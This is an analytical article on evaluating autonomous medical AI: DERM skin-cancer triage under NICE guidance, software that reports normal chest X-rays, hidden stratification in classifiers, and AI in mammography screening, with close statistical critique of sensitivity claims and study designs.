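DERM labelled 100 of the 3,708 cancers as suitable for discharge, including 33 of the 664 melanomas. These samples are large enough to estimate sensitivity fairly precisely, with a 95% confidence interval for melanoma of about 93% to 96%.

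The missing diagnoses are a bigger concern than the sample size. More than a quarter of the lesions assessed by a recent version of DERM had no final diagnosis, sometimes because a hospital had not sent its data and sometimes because a dermatologist had examined the patient and seen no need for a biopsy. Few of those lesions are likely to be cancers. But if both DERM and the second reader cleared a melanoma, it would not be counted as a miss. Because of this verification bias, the true sensitivity is probably somewhat below 95%.

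NHS England, which runs the health service, told NICE that negative predictive value was a better measure. This is the share of discharged patients who don't have the disease. For melanoma, NHS England gave figures of 99.8% for DERM and 98.9% for dermatologists seeing patients in person. The two figures come from different patients, and at the 2.5% prevalence in the DERM data, even discharging patients at random would give a value of 97.5%.

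### Why overlapping intervals do not show equivalence

Two studies led by company researchers compared DERM directly with dermatologists. In DERM-003 (Marsden, Morgan and colleagues, 2023, *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology*), the dermatologists saw patients in person. In DERM-005 (Marsden and Kemos, 2024), they worked from photographs, a practice called teledermatology.

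| Study | Sensitivity, DERM (95% interval) | Sensitivity, dermatologists (95% interval) | Specificity, DERM | Specificity, dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-003, 585 lesions | 96.0% (92.6–98.0) | 93.8% (90.0–96.3) | 45.0% | 77.4% |
| DERM-005, 782 lesions | 94.0% (84.7–98.1) | 97.0% (88.7–99.5) | 73.3% | 71.9% |

DERM had slightly higher sensitivity in DERM-003 but also produced far more false alarms, so the higher sensitivity may only reflect a lower cut-off. NICE's committee also worried about the reference standard, because for lesions without a biopsy it was one dermatologist's diagnosis.

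DERM-005 is closer to the decision hospitals face, because many of them already use teledermatology. The percentages are based on 67 cancers, of which DERM found 63 and the dermatologists 65. The two confidence intervals overlap almost completely, which means that the study was too small to tell the two methods apart, not that they are equally good. Intervals widen as the number of cases falls, so a study with 20 cancers would have produced even more overlap.

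Showing that DERM is no worse than the dermatologists requires a confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity. DERM's sensitivity was three percentage points lower. If DERM and the dermatologists missed entirely different cancers, a rough 95% interval runs from about 10 points worse to 4 points better. If DERM's four misses included both of the dermatologists', it runs from about 7 points worse to 1 point better. In either case, DERM would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of two or even five points.

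One of the study's co-authors replied that the team had designed it to test specificity, and doubted that a study large enough to test sensitivity would be ethical or affordable. If DERM and dermatologists both find 95% of cancers and err independently, a trial needs about 1,900 cancers to have an 80% chance of showing that DERM's sensitivity is no more than two percentage points lower. That is 28 times as many cancers as DERM-005 had. But the services using DERM had already recorded 3,708 cancers by November 2023. If dermatologists had also read all the photographs from those services without knowing DERM's answer, NICE would have had a large enough comparison.

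Even that number might not settle the question for melanoma. DERM-005 included seven melanomas, and DERM and the dermatologists each missed one.

### A draft, an appeal and a different answer

In its draft, NICE pointed out that a sensitivity of 95% means 1 in 20 melanomas could be misdiagnosed and the patient wrongly discharged. NICE was unsure whether DERM was as sensitive as teledermatology, and concluded that hospitals needed more research before using it.

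Skin Analytics objected that the draft implied dermatologists never miss a melanoma. It cited a Cochrane systematic review in which dermatologists examining patients in person with a dermatoscope found 92% of melanomas. Independent evaluators from the University of Surrey and the consultancy Unity Insights thought it unfair to penalise DERM for the lack of good data on existing practice. NHS England wanted hospitals to use DERM while collecting data. The British Association of Dermatologists, by contrast, asked for "substantially more evidence" before anyone removed the second read.

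Appellants then claimed that NICE had breached its own published process for early assessments. Under that process, a technology qualifies for use with data collection if patients and professionals show some acceptance of it, its risks are acceptable and there is acceptable evidence of potential benefit. Significant uncertainty about risks or benefits leads to a research-only recommendation instead. The appeal panel concluded that the committee had not followed this process, and that DERM qualified for use on the committee's own findings. NICE amended its recommendation accordingly.

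The main accuracy figures, 97% and 95% from the same 27,747 lesions, were the same in the draft and final guidance, but the final guidance required less proof. The draft required evidence that DERM was as good as a well-run teledermatology service, while for the final guidance it was enough that there was no evidence it was worse. This standard is defensible if waiting also does harm. At least a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas are found in patients on non-urgent lists, and 441,000 people were waiting on those lists in July 2024.

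The panel's summary nevertheless overstates the case. When discussing accuracy, the committee said it was "not certain" that DERM had equivalent sensitivity, but the panel's list of benefits states without qualification that DERM would not miss more cancers than a dermatologist. DERM-005 does not support that claim, because DERM missed two more.

NICE's final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows DERM only where hospitals are generating the evidence NICE asked for. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and to move to autonomous use once there is "local confidence" in how they run DERM, but it doesn't specify how many cases or what level of sensitivity would justify that confidence. One trust in the east of England stopped its second read in September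 2024, before the final guidance. A doctor there reported four missed cancers among almost 9,000 cases.

### What review adds to 10,000 referrals

NICE's external assessors estimated that a second read could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. If DERM assessed 10,000 referrals, 6% of them with cancer, a second read could therefore catch about 18 more cancers. The assessors expected DERM to propose discharging roughly half of referrals, which would be 5,000 here. At the two trusts Thomas, Hyde and colleagues studied, second readers overturned 40% and 49% of proposed discharges. At those rates, they would overturn 2,000 to 2,450 of the 5,000.

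| | DERM alone | DERM with a second read |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers discharged, out of 600 | 30 | 12 |
| Patients discharged | 5,000 | 2,500 to 3,000 |
| Patients passed to hospital dermatologists | 5,000 | 7,000 to 7,500 |

The second readers review 5,000 sets of photographs and catch 18 cancers, about one for every 280 reviews. They also send back between 2,000 and 2,500 patients, of whom more than 99% have no cancer. Results from real services are similar. In the Surrey and Unity Insights evaluation, 754 overturned cases included 7 cancers, or 1 in 108. At the two trusts in Thomas and colleagues' study, hospital dermatologists found no skin cancers among the overturned cases.

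These reviewers may not be adding much skill. A reviewer who sent back 40% to 50% of the discharges at random would catch 12 to 15 of the 30 missed cancers, compared with 18 in the example. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 98% estimate draws on data from Edge Health, another consultancy, whose evaluation recorded an overturn rate of only 29%. At that rate, a reviewer choosing at random would catch 9. A better test would compare the second read with DERM set to a stricter cut-off that sends back the same number of patients.

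Under the decision rule, review is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds its cost. Skin Analytics charges £17 for a second read, and it costs £8.20 for an NHS dermatologist to look at a patient who is sent back. That comes to about £5,700 for each extra cancer caught, not counting appointments or biopsies. A missed melanoma surely does more harm than that, but a basal cell carcinoma found some months late may not. Of the 100 cancers DERM missed in the service data, 46 were basal cell carcinomas.

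The company's own economic model gives a less clear-cut result. Compared with autonomous use, the second read costs £21 more per patient and adds 0.0008 of a year in full health, or about seven hours. That is roughly £25,000 per year in full health, in the middle of the £20,000 to £30,000 range that NICE has traditionally been willing to pay.

The scarcer resource is dermatologists' time. In the same model, DERM alone discharges 36.9% of patients, teledermatology without DERM 30.9%, and DERM with a second read only 15.7%. If these figures are right, a hospital that requires the second read would discharge more patients without DERM. But the first two figures are doubtful. The model assumes that teledermatology clears only 35% of patients without cancer, while a Cochrane review found 84.3%. With the Cochrane figures, teledermatology is cheaper than DERM with or without review.

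The strongest argument for dropping the second read is that dermatologists could use the time to find cancers in other patients. If the time saved lets a hospital diagnose more than 18 equally dangerous cancers earlier among patients on its non-urgent list, patients gain overall. NICE's committee was not convinced that the change would save that much time. Some urgent referrals turn out to be inflammatory conditions such as psoriasis, which DERM doesn't diagnose. A dermatologist might have treated these patients at the first appointment, but after a discharge by DERM they may join the non-urgent list.

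### Review retained for black and brown skin

NICE made one exception to autonomous use. For people with black or brown skin, a healthcare professional must review DERM's answer throughout the three years. By January 2024, DERM had assessed 1,474 lesions on skin types V and VI, the darkest of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale. Of those with a confirmed diagnosis, 26 were cancers, and DERM flagged all of them.

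The classifier missed none of the 26 cancers in darker skin, but by the calculation behind the rule of three, its true miss rate could still be up to about 11%. The observed miss rate in lighter skin was 2.8%. Only three of the 26 cancers were melanomas, so the upper bound for melanoma alone is 63%. Skin Analytics complained that NICE's remark about small numbers was misleading, because the share of its patients with skin types V and VI is about the same as the share of urgent referrals who are Black or Asian. That comparison answers a charge of biased selection, but the upper bound depends on the number of cancers, not the share of patients.

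DERM's strong results on cancers also leave out those on the palms and soles, which DERM may not assess. Lesions there carry a higher risk of cancer, and people from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more likely to have them.

Expected harm alone would not justify singling out Black and Asian patients for review. Only 0.4% of their urgent referrals lead to a skin cancer diagnosis, compared with 6.6% for White patients. If DERM missed 11% of cancers in Black and Asian patients and 5% in White patients, it would wrongly discharge about 4 in 10,000 Black and Asian patients and 33 in 10,000 White patients. Even if it missed 63% of cancers in Black and Asian patients, it would wrongly discharge only about 25 in 10,000 of them.

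Review makes sense here for other reasons. If DERM is less accurate on dark skin, the errors would keep falling on the same group of patients, and without review hospitals might take years to notice. Review also provides some of the diagnoses needed to check whether DERM has this weakness. It adds little work, because patients with dark skin make up about 3.5% of those in DERM's services. NHS England sends their photographs to a dermatologist as well as to DERM, so they still get the full benefit of a quick assessment.

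Skin Analytics replied that doctors do worse with these patients too. Of Black patients with skin cancer, 48.9% have it diagnosed through the urgent pathway, compared with 67.3% of White patients, and a smaller share of their melanomas are found at an early stage (79% against at least 94%). These serious failings arise largely before a dermatologist sees the patient, when a family doctor chooses the wrong referral pathway or the patient comes late. The company acknowledges that there are no data on how accurately dermatologists diagnose skin cancer on black and brown skin. Its figures are therefore a reason to refer more of these patients urgently, but they don't show whether DERM or a dermatologist would judge the same photograph better.

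Three years will probably not be enough to settle the question. If cancers keep arriving at the rate of the first 26, it will take more than eight years to collect the 59 needed to bring the upper bound down to 5%, and more than seventy to collect 59 melanomas. These times will shorten as more hospitals adopt DERM. NICE's clinical experts also want researchers to measure skin colour with a spectrophotometer, because the Fitzpatrick scale is less accurate, but few clinics have one.

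### What patients think of having no human check

In a survey of 268 patients that Skin Analytics ran with Chelsea and Westminster Hospital, 62% said they would rather have a computer assess their skin than wait weeks to see a dermatologist in person (Medical Device Network, *Poll finds NHS patients would rather be assessed by AI*). Because the two options also differed in waiting time, the survey doesn't show how many patients would give up the human check if the wait were the same.

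NHS England reported that at one trust using DERM autonomously, 99.95% of patients had consented. Those who refused would have joined a waiting list for a dermatologist. The doctor who had complained about false alarms told NICE that many patients arrive without properly understanding the pathway, despite good leaflets.

People were less keen on removing the human check. Edge Health surveyed 115 patients, who liked the idea of AI helping doctors but were more cautious about AI replacing them. In the Surrey and Unity Insights evaluation, 85% rated the service good or very good, but staff had generally told patients that a dermatologist would also look at their pictures. Some patients said in interviews that this reassurance was important to them. The lay members of NICE's committee preferred face-to-face assessment, and worried that people discharged by software alone would not trust the result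 and would go back to their family doctor. If many did, some of the time saved would be lost.

### Results since the guidance

The company's latest data are better than those NICE saw. In *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, who all work for Skin Analytics, report on 150,854 patients seen between December 2023 and November 2025. DERM found 96.9% of 1,889 melanomas (confidence interval 96.1% to 97.6%), so the miss rate is now nearer 1 in 30 than 1 in 20.

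The melanomas DERM missed were more often early ones. Its sensitivity was 98.1% for the 1,041 invasive melanomas reported in Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK*. This implies that it missed about 20 invasive melanomas and 39 melanomas in situ, which are still confined to the top layer of the skin. Its average sensitivity for melanoma therefore slightly understates its performance on the cancers that matter most.

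DERM cleared 87.1% of the lesions that dermatologists had judged benign by eye, but only 23.7% of those that a biopsy showed to be benign. Evidently, DERM tends to flag the same lesions that dermatologists find suspicious. If both also tend to classify the same melanomas as benign, a second read of the photographs will miss some of the cancers it is meant to catch. A dermatologist gave every lesion a second read to limit verification bias. That helps, but a melanoma that both DERM and the dermatologist classified as benign is still counted as benign.

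A prospective study of a device called DERM+, presented by company researchers in March 2026, had a weaker result for melanoma. Dermsquared's *AAD* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 93.7% for melanoma, 100% for squamous cell carcinoma and 99.2% for basal cell carcinoma. The other question NICE left open was capacity. Skin Analytics' *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks* (2026) cites research by Chelsea and Westminster Hospital under the headline that DERM "frees up 62% more dermatologist capacity".

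Hospitals that drop the second read will find it harder to produce figures like McLauchlan and colleagues'. Skin Analytics told NICE that it would keep sending a set share of discharges for review. If that share were 10%, reviewers in the example of 10,000 referrals would see 500 of the 5,000 discharges, including about 3 cancers, and would catch 2 of them. If DERM's sensitivity fell from 95% to 90%, they would catch about 4, and no hospital could tell that difference from chance. Over 100,000 referrals, they would catch about 18 cancers at 95% sensitivity and 36 at 90%, which would be a clear warning. A single trust would need years to see that many patients, so trusts will have to pool their results.

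## Chest X-rays: similar numbers of errors, unequal harm

Counting every miss equally can make software that reads chest X-rays look safer than it is. In a Danish study, a classifier and the hospitals' radiologists each missed 158 abnormal X-rays, but 27 of the classifier's misses were critical, compared with 14 of the radiologists'. Equal counting slightly overstates the harm from DERM's missed melanomas, which are more often early ones.

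### Letting software report normal X-rays

A radiologist usually writes a report on every chest X-ray, even those that show nothing wrong. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) write in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that the UK has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and that an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. Under selective automation, software would write the reports for X-rays it scored as clearly normal and leave the rest to a radiologist.

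In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a European safety certificate, the CE mark, for ChestLink, which works in this way. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* calls it the first approved imaging software to make diagnoses autonomously, but IDx-DR was approved earlier. AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* reports the company's claim that ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays in pilots with 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors. A sensitivity of 99% means that ChestLink cleared some abnormal X-rays, so the claim of no clinically relevant errors depends on who judged which errors were relevant.

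### ChestLink in Copenhagen

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on X-rays of 1,529 patients, taken at four hospitals in and around Copenhagen in January 2020. Chest radiologists who had not seen its output supplied the reference standard. ChestLink cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study. It also cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, giving it a sensitivity of 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the original radiology reports.

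This comparison favors the software. The reference standard counted minor abnormalities, which a radiologist may notice but choose not to report. ChestLink also flagged 72% of the normal X-rays. That rate would be unacceptable for a radiologist, but when ChestLink raises a false alarm, a radiologist simply reads the X-ray as usual.

The result for serious findings is more persuasive. ChestLink cleared 1 of 617 X-rays with a critical abnormality, while radiologists missed 39 of 597 in their reports. The X-ray ChestLink cleared showed a very subtle pneumonia, and the radiologist had also reported that X-ray as normal, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*. Leaving ChestLink's cleared X-rays unread would therefore have added no critical misses in this sample.

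### How much sensitivity to give up

ChestLink came with its cut-off already set. In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Plesner's group next asked what cut-off such software should have. They used a different product, which AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* identifies as Annalise Enterprise CXR. Its maker adapted it to give each X-ray a single score for how likely it was to contain something worth reporting.

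The study included 1,961 consecutive patients from four Danish hospitals, with one X-ray each. Two chest radiologists, who did not see the software's output, labelled 1,231 X-rays "remarkable" and 730 "unremarkable", which could include X-rays with harmless abnormalities. By this looser standard, the original reports had a sensitivity of 87.2%.

The table shows the trade-off at four cut-offs. The numbers missed are calculated from the sensitivities, and the share cleared in the last row comes from Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine.

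| Software's sensitivity | Remarkable X-rays missed, of 1,231 | Unremarkable X-rays cleared, of 730 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 | 179 (24.5%) |
| 99.0% | 12 | 344 (47.1%) |
| 98.0% | about 25 | 385 (52.7%) |
| 95.4% | about 57 | about 461 (63.2%) |

Lowering sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 165 more unremarkable X-rays but adds 11 misses, or 15 more X-rays cleared for each extra miss. Lowering it further to 98.0% clears only about three more for each extra miss. On these figures, a hospital would need a strong reason to go below 99%.

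The researchers found these cut-offs using the same X-rays they measured the results on. The cut-off that gave 99.9% here might give less at another hospital with different machines and patients.

### Equal misses, unequal severity

To compare the kinds of mistakes, the researchers lowered the software's sensitivity to 87.2% to match the reports'. A chest radiologist then graded every missed X-ray without knowing whether the software or the report had missed it. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) defines a finding as critical if the grader would have phoned the referring doctor at once, checked whether the doctor already knew, or called for follow-up imaging in the report. A finding was clinically significant if the grader would have expected the doctor to act on it, and insignificant if not.

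| Severity of the missed finding | Software | Radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 (2.2%) | 14 (1.1%) |
| Clinically significant | 51 (4.1%) | 44 (3.6%) |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 (6.5%) | 100 (8.1%) |
| All | 158 | 158 |

The percentages are shares of the 1,231 remarkable X-rays. Only the difference in critical misses is hard to attribute to chance (P = 0.01), and it is based on 41 misses and one person's grading.

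Suppose a critical miss does 100 units of harm, a significant one 10 and an insignificant one none. The software's misses then do 27 × 100 + 51 × 10 = 3,210 units of harm, and the reports' misses do 14 × 100 + 44 × 10 = 1,840. The software does about 75% more harm with the same number of misses. The size of the gap depends on the weights, but the software does more harm whenever a critical miss counts for more than a significant one and a significant one for more than an insignificant one.

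### Whether the software must be more sensitive than the radiologist

Louis Plesner, the lead author, concluded that software reporting normal X-rays has to be more sensitive than the radiologist, or the standard of care will fall. He thought the software's mistakes were worse because radiologists consider the patient's clinical situation and the software does not.

His conclusion is right for this software, but higher sensitivity is not enough. Under selective automation, radiologists still read the flagged X-rays and miss some findings on them. The software's misses add to theirs, except where a radiologist would have missed the same finding.

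The study's abstract does not give the number of findings that both the software and the reports missed, but its P values allow an estimate, because the test behind them uses only the X-rays that one missed and the other caught. The software and the reports must both have missed about 10 critical findings, with about 17 more missed by the software alone and 4 by the reports alone. Across all three grades, both missed about 45. If the software had cleared X-rays at 87.2% sensitivity and radiologists had read the rest as before, missed findings would have risen from 158 to about 270, and critical ones from 14 to about 31.

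The study also reports that at 95.4% sensitivity the software made no more critical misses than the reports, but the same problem applies. The software's 14 critical misses at that cut-off are among the earlier 27, about 10 of which the reports also missed. At least three of the 14 would therefore be findings that a radiologist had caught, and the total would be between 17 and 28 rather than 14.

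A hospital needs to know how many serious findings the software would clear that a radiologist would have reported. Three X-rays described by RSNA show the difference:

- At every cut-off, the software missed a faint rib fracture in a 49-year-old woman. The report had missed it too, so removing the radiologist would have changed nothing for her.
- At 98.0% sensitivity, the software cleared the X-ray of a 67-year-old woman with a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist had reported it and referred her for a CT scan. At 99.0% the software flagged it.
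- At 98.0% it also cleared an X-ray showing a catheter that might have entered the wrong vein, which the report had called unremarkable as well.

The software's sensitivity of 98.0% was far higher than that of the reports, but the woman with the tumour would still have been worse off with the software. At 99.9% sensitivity, it missed only the rib fracture.

Plesner's explanation for the worse mistakes is plausible, but the study did not test it. A test would need radiologists to read the same X-rays with and without the clinical information. The scoring method may also have contributed. The maker put 85 predictions on a common scale and used the highest as the score for the whole X-ray, so a possible tumour did not necessarily count for more than a minor finding. Software that weighted findings by severity might miss fewer critical findings at the same overall sensitivity.

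These estimates also assume that radiologists would read the remaining X-rays as well as they do now. They might do better with more time for each. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists would do worse, because reading only difficult X-rays is tiring and those who rarely see a normal chest may lose confidence in calling one normal.

### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

Severity grading shows how much harm a miss could do, but not why a classifier misses the dangerous cases. One possible reason is hidden stratification, where one label covers visibly different kinds of case.

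The best-known example is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. It can kill if untreated. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a classifier built from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its errors found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was present.

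In the test set, 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain. The area under the ROC curve was 0.94 for those with a drain, 0.77 for those without, and 0.87 overall, close to the published figure for that type of classifier. An area of 0.77 means an X-ray with an untreated pneumothorax scored higher than one with no pneumothorax only 77% of the time. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise the drain, which is useless to doctors because they already know about those patients.

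Software that clears only normal X-rays should flag any X-ray with a drain, but these easy cases can raise its measured sensitivity even if it misses small, untreated pneumothoraces. RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray* reports that in another Danish study, four commercial products found between 63% and 90% of pneumothoraces in a set of 2,040 X-rays and did worse on smaller findings. Only one product, at its most sensitive setting, caught a very subtle pneumothorax that the radiologist had reported in a 78-year-old man.

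Even recent summaries can be falsely reassuring about rare findings. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review from November 2026, discusses a study in which 99.7% of patients whom the software cleared of pneumothorax did not have one. Only four of the study's 346 X-rays showed a pneumothorax, and the software found three of them. Clearing all 346 patients would have been right 98.8% of the time.

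Researchers can look for such groups automatically, with mixed success. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used an algorithm to cluster pneumothorax X-rays by the features the classifier had extracted. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, a difference that anyone inspecting the clusters would have noticed. On X-rays of bones and joints, the clusters hardly differed in the characteristics that mattered. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* points out that training leads a classifier to ignore differences it treats as irrelevant, so its own features may not separate the images it handles badly.

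### The 2026 evidence review

In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026), Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues reviewed eleven studies of software that sorts normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. Pooled sensitivity was 97.8% (95% confidence interval 94.8% to 99.1%). They conclude that such systems "are ready to be implemented in clinical practice".

Their own assessment of the evidence hardly supports this. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low and judge five of the eleven studies, including the ChestLink study in Copenhagen, to be at high risk of bias. Only two studies were prospective. In an Indian study of about a million X-rays, the software cleared 99.8% of them and missed a third of the abnormal ones. The pooled figures also give every abnormality equal weight, so we cannot use them to answer the question raised by the 2024 Danish study.

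The review relies heavily on a Moscow trial that Vasilev and several of the same colleagues ran. Software sorted 575,549 X-rays from preventive check-ups and cleared 54.8% of them. The review lists 290 missed abnormalities, about one for every 1,090 X-rays cleared, and gives a sensitivity of 99.9%.

That sensitivity is doubtful. According to the review's table, 45% of these people had an abnormal X-ray and the software raised no false alarms, but elsewhere the review gives the usual rate of abnormal chest X-rays as 1% to 20%. The most likely explanation is that the trial counted every flagged X-ray as abnormal. With 290 misses, the sensitivity would be 99.0% if only 5% of the X-rays were truly abnormal, and 95.0% if only 1% were. The rate of one miss per 1,090 cleared X-rays is more informative, though the review does not grade those misses by severity.

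Vasilev and colleagues also describe a proposal to have two independent products read each X-ray and to clear it only if both agree. They expect this to eliminate clinically significant errors and still cut costs by 40.4%, compared with 43.7% for one product. Two products would miss less than one, but they may fail on the same cases. All four products in the Danish comparison missed a faint shadow that the radiologist had reported beside the heart of a 31-year-old woman with a month-long cough.

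### Where hospitals use it

Šeškinės Poliklinika, a large public clinic in Vilnius, uses ChestLink for occupational health checks, where most people are healthy. ChestLink clears about 80% of these X-rays, according to Oxipit, and the examining doctor can proceed without waiting for a radiologist. Reimbursement rules still require a radiologist to sign every report, but a signature that comes after the doctor has acted can't stop the decision from taking effect, so it doesn't count as human review.

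Hospitals with sicker patients have moved more slowly. In tests on about 20,000 X-rays at Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, ChestLink could report 15–20% of them at 99.9% sensitivity. According to Oxipit, the hospital has not begun autonomous use, because the law requires a doctor to validate the result. Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year and spent three to four minutes reading each one, so autonomous use would save roughly 170 to 310 hours a year, less than a fifth of one full-time job.

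In Norway, the Vestre Viken hospital trust began a pilot in June 2025 in which ChestLink drafts reports on normal X-rays and radiologists check them. The trust hopes to drop the check eventually, according to Oxipit (2025). A pilot like this could count the serious findings that ChestLink missed but a radiologist caught, which most of the published evidence doesn't report. The count will be too low if radiologists tend to agree with drafts they have seen, so some of them should read the X-ray before seeing the draft.

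British hospitals cannot take the final step yet. Nash and colleagues explain that radiation rules require a human to sign off each report, and that radiologists have not agreed on what counts as a "normal" chest X-ray. A report must also consider what the result means for the patient. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal.

Nash and colleagues suggest that, if the rules change, radiologists should re-read a random sample of the cleared X-rays, because hospitals would otherwise lose their usual way of finding reporting errors. At the miss rate in the Moscow trial, a hospital that re-read 1,000 cleared X-rays would expect to find about one missed abnormality, which might well be trivial.

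## Mammograms with a radiologist still reading: reader studies and the Swedish trial

In the Danish chest X-ray study, one radiologist decided how serious each missed finding was. Breast screening has a more objective check. Programmes invite the same women every two or three years, and if a cancer grows large enough to notice in the meantime, doctors will diagnose it whatever the screening result was. A large Swedish trial compared screening with and without AI by counting the cancers diagnosed between screenings. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial tested removing one of two human readers.

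### Double reading, recall and interval cancers

Most European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German version, in which the two radiologists work independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist, and if the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests such as ultrasound or MRI. Of every 1,000 women in the study, the programme recalled 42, of whom about 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer.

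An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. These cancers are the best available measure of hard cases in breast screening because the whole screening procedure missed them. They are also diagnosed regardless of what the radiologists or the software concluded, so verification bias affects them much less than the figures for DERM. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, so the count mainly reflects the most harmful misses.

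Many interval cancers, however, do not result from anyone's mistake. In *The occurrence of interval cancers in the Nijmegen screening programme*, Peeters, Verbeek and colleagues (1989) re-examined the mammograms of 158 Dutch cases. The screening programme had missed 26% of the cancers because of reader error or technical faults. Another 16% were invisible on a mammogram even at diagnosis, and the remaining 58% had shown no suspicious signs at the earlier screening. Even a perfect reader would have prevented only about a quarter of these interval cancers.

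The count also leaves out slow-growing cancers that radiologists miss once and find at the next screening. In *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, radiologists reviewed the previous mammograms of 1,225 women whose cancers had been found at screening. They judged that 22% of the cancers had been visible and missed, and another 32% had shown minimal signs.

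### Better than radiologists in the laboratory

Before the Swedish trial, most of the evidence came from software reading old mammograms. *Standalone AI for Breast Cancer Detection at Screening Digital Mammography* (Yoon, Strand and Baltzer, 2023) pooled six reader studies and, separately, seven studies that compared the software with radiologists' original decisions in real screening.

| | Radiologists | Software |
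|---|---|---|
| **Six reader studies** | | |
| Sensitivity | 72.4% | 80.8% |
| Specificity | 81.6% | 76.9% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| **Seven studies of original decisions** | | |
| Sensitivity | 72.6% | 75.8% |
| Specificity | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.96 | 0.89 |

The software clearly outperformed the radiologists in the reader studies (P = 0.002). Compared with the radiologists' original decisions, it had a smaller area under the curve, but that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.15). The radiologists' area of 0.96 is also a rough estimate, because their actual decisions to recall or not give only one point on the curve, and researchers have to infer the rest.

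Sensitivity and specificity are a safer guide. Compared with the original decisions, the software found slightly more cancers and raised slightly more false alarms. If 7 women in 1,000 have cancer, that is one extra cancer found for about 36 extra false alarms, a trade-off that a lower cut-off alone could produce. Yoon and colleagues conclude that software did as well as or better than individual radiologists, but, as with DERM and the dermatologists, not finding a clear difference does not show that the two are equal. They also cite an earlier review in which 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than the original radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two radiologists together.

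Verification bias affects comparisons with original decisions too, because a real cancer that only the software flagged may count as a false alarm. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* reduced this problem by following 249,402 Danish screenings for two years. The software's cut-off was set to match the sensitivity of the first radiologist to read each mammogram, so it found almost the same number of cancers as these first readers (1,292 against 1,291). It found fewer of the cancers detected at screening (1,166 against 1,252) and more of the later interval cancers (126 against 39).

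Part of that pattern follows from the definitions, since an interval cancer is one that the radiologists' double reading missed. Still, the software flagged more than a fifth of those cancers, which is a good reason to use it alongside a radiologist even though it was no more sensitive overall.

### Why radiologists read differently in a study

In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had earlier read in the clinic, mixed with other mammograms. On average, they had performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another. A reader study can therefore make software look better by comparing it with radiologists performing below their usual standard.

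The extra cancers in reader studies may also change how people search. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 American radiologists over nine months. Adding them slowly kept the share of mammograms showing cancer to only about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

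The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory (27%) than in the clinic (20%), though this difference could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues suggest that when cancers are rare, people stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence to call something suspicious.

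The experiment could not separate the effect of cancer's rarity from the effect of the change of setting. A radiologist who knows that no patient will suffer may recall patients more freely. The two experiments also gave conflicting results on whether radiologists do better in the clinic or the laboratory, and 50 cancers are too few to settle it. But both give reason to doubt that a radiologist's laboratory score applies to ordinary work.

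Software gives a mammogram the same score regardless of the other cases in the set. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, found that its area under the curve was almost identical in test sets with added cancers (0.891) and in consecutive screening cases (0.889). This suggests most of the difference in results between the two kinds of study comes from the radiologists. Some of it probably comes from the mammograms or the cut-offs, because in Yoon and colleagues' figures the software's specificity was also much lower in reader studies.

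### The Swedish trial

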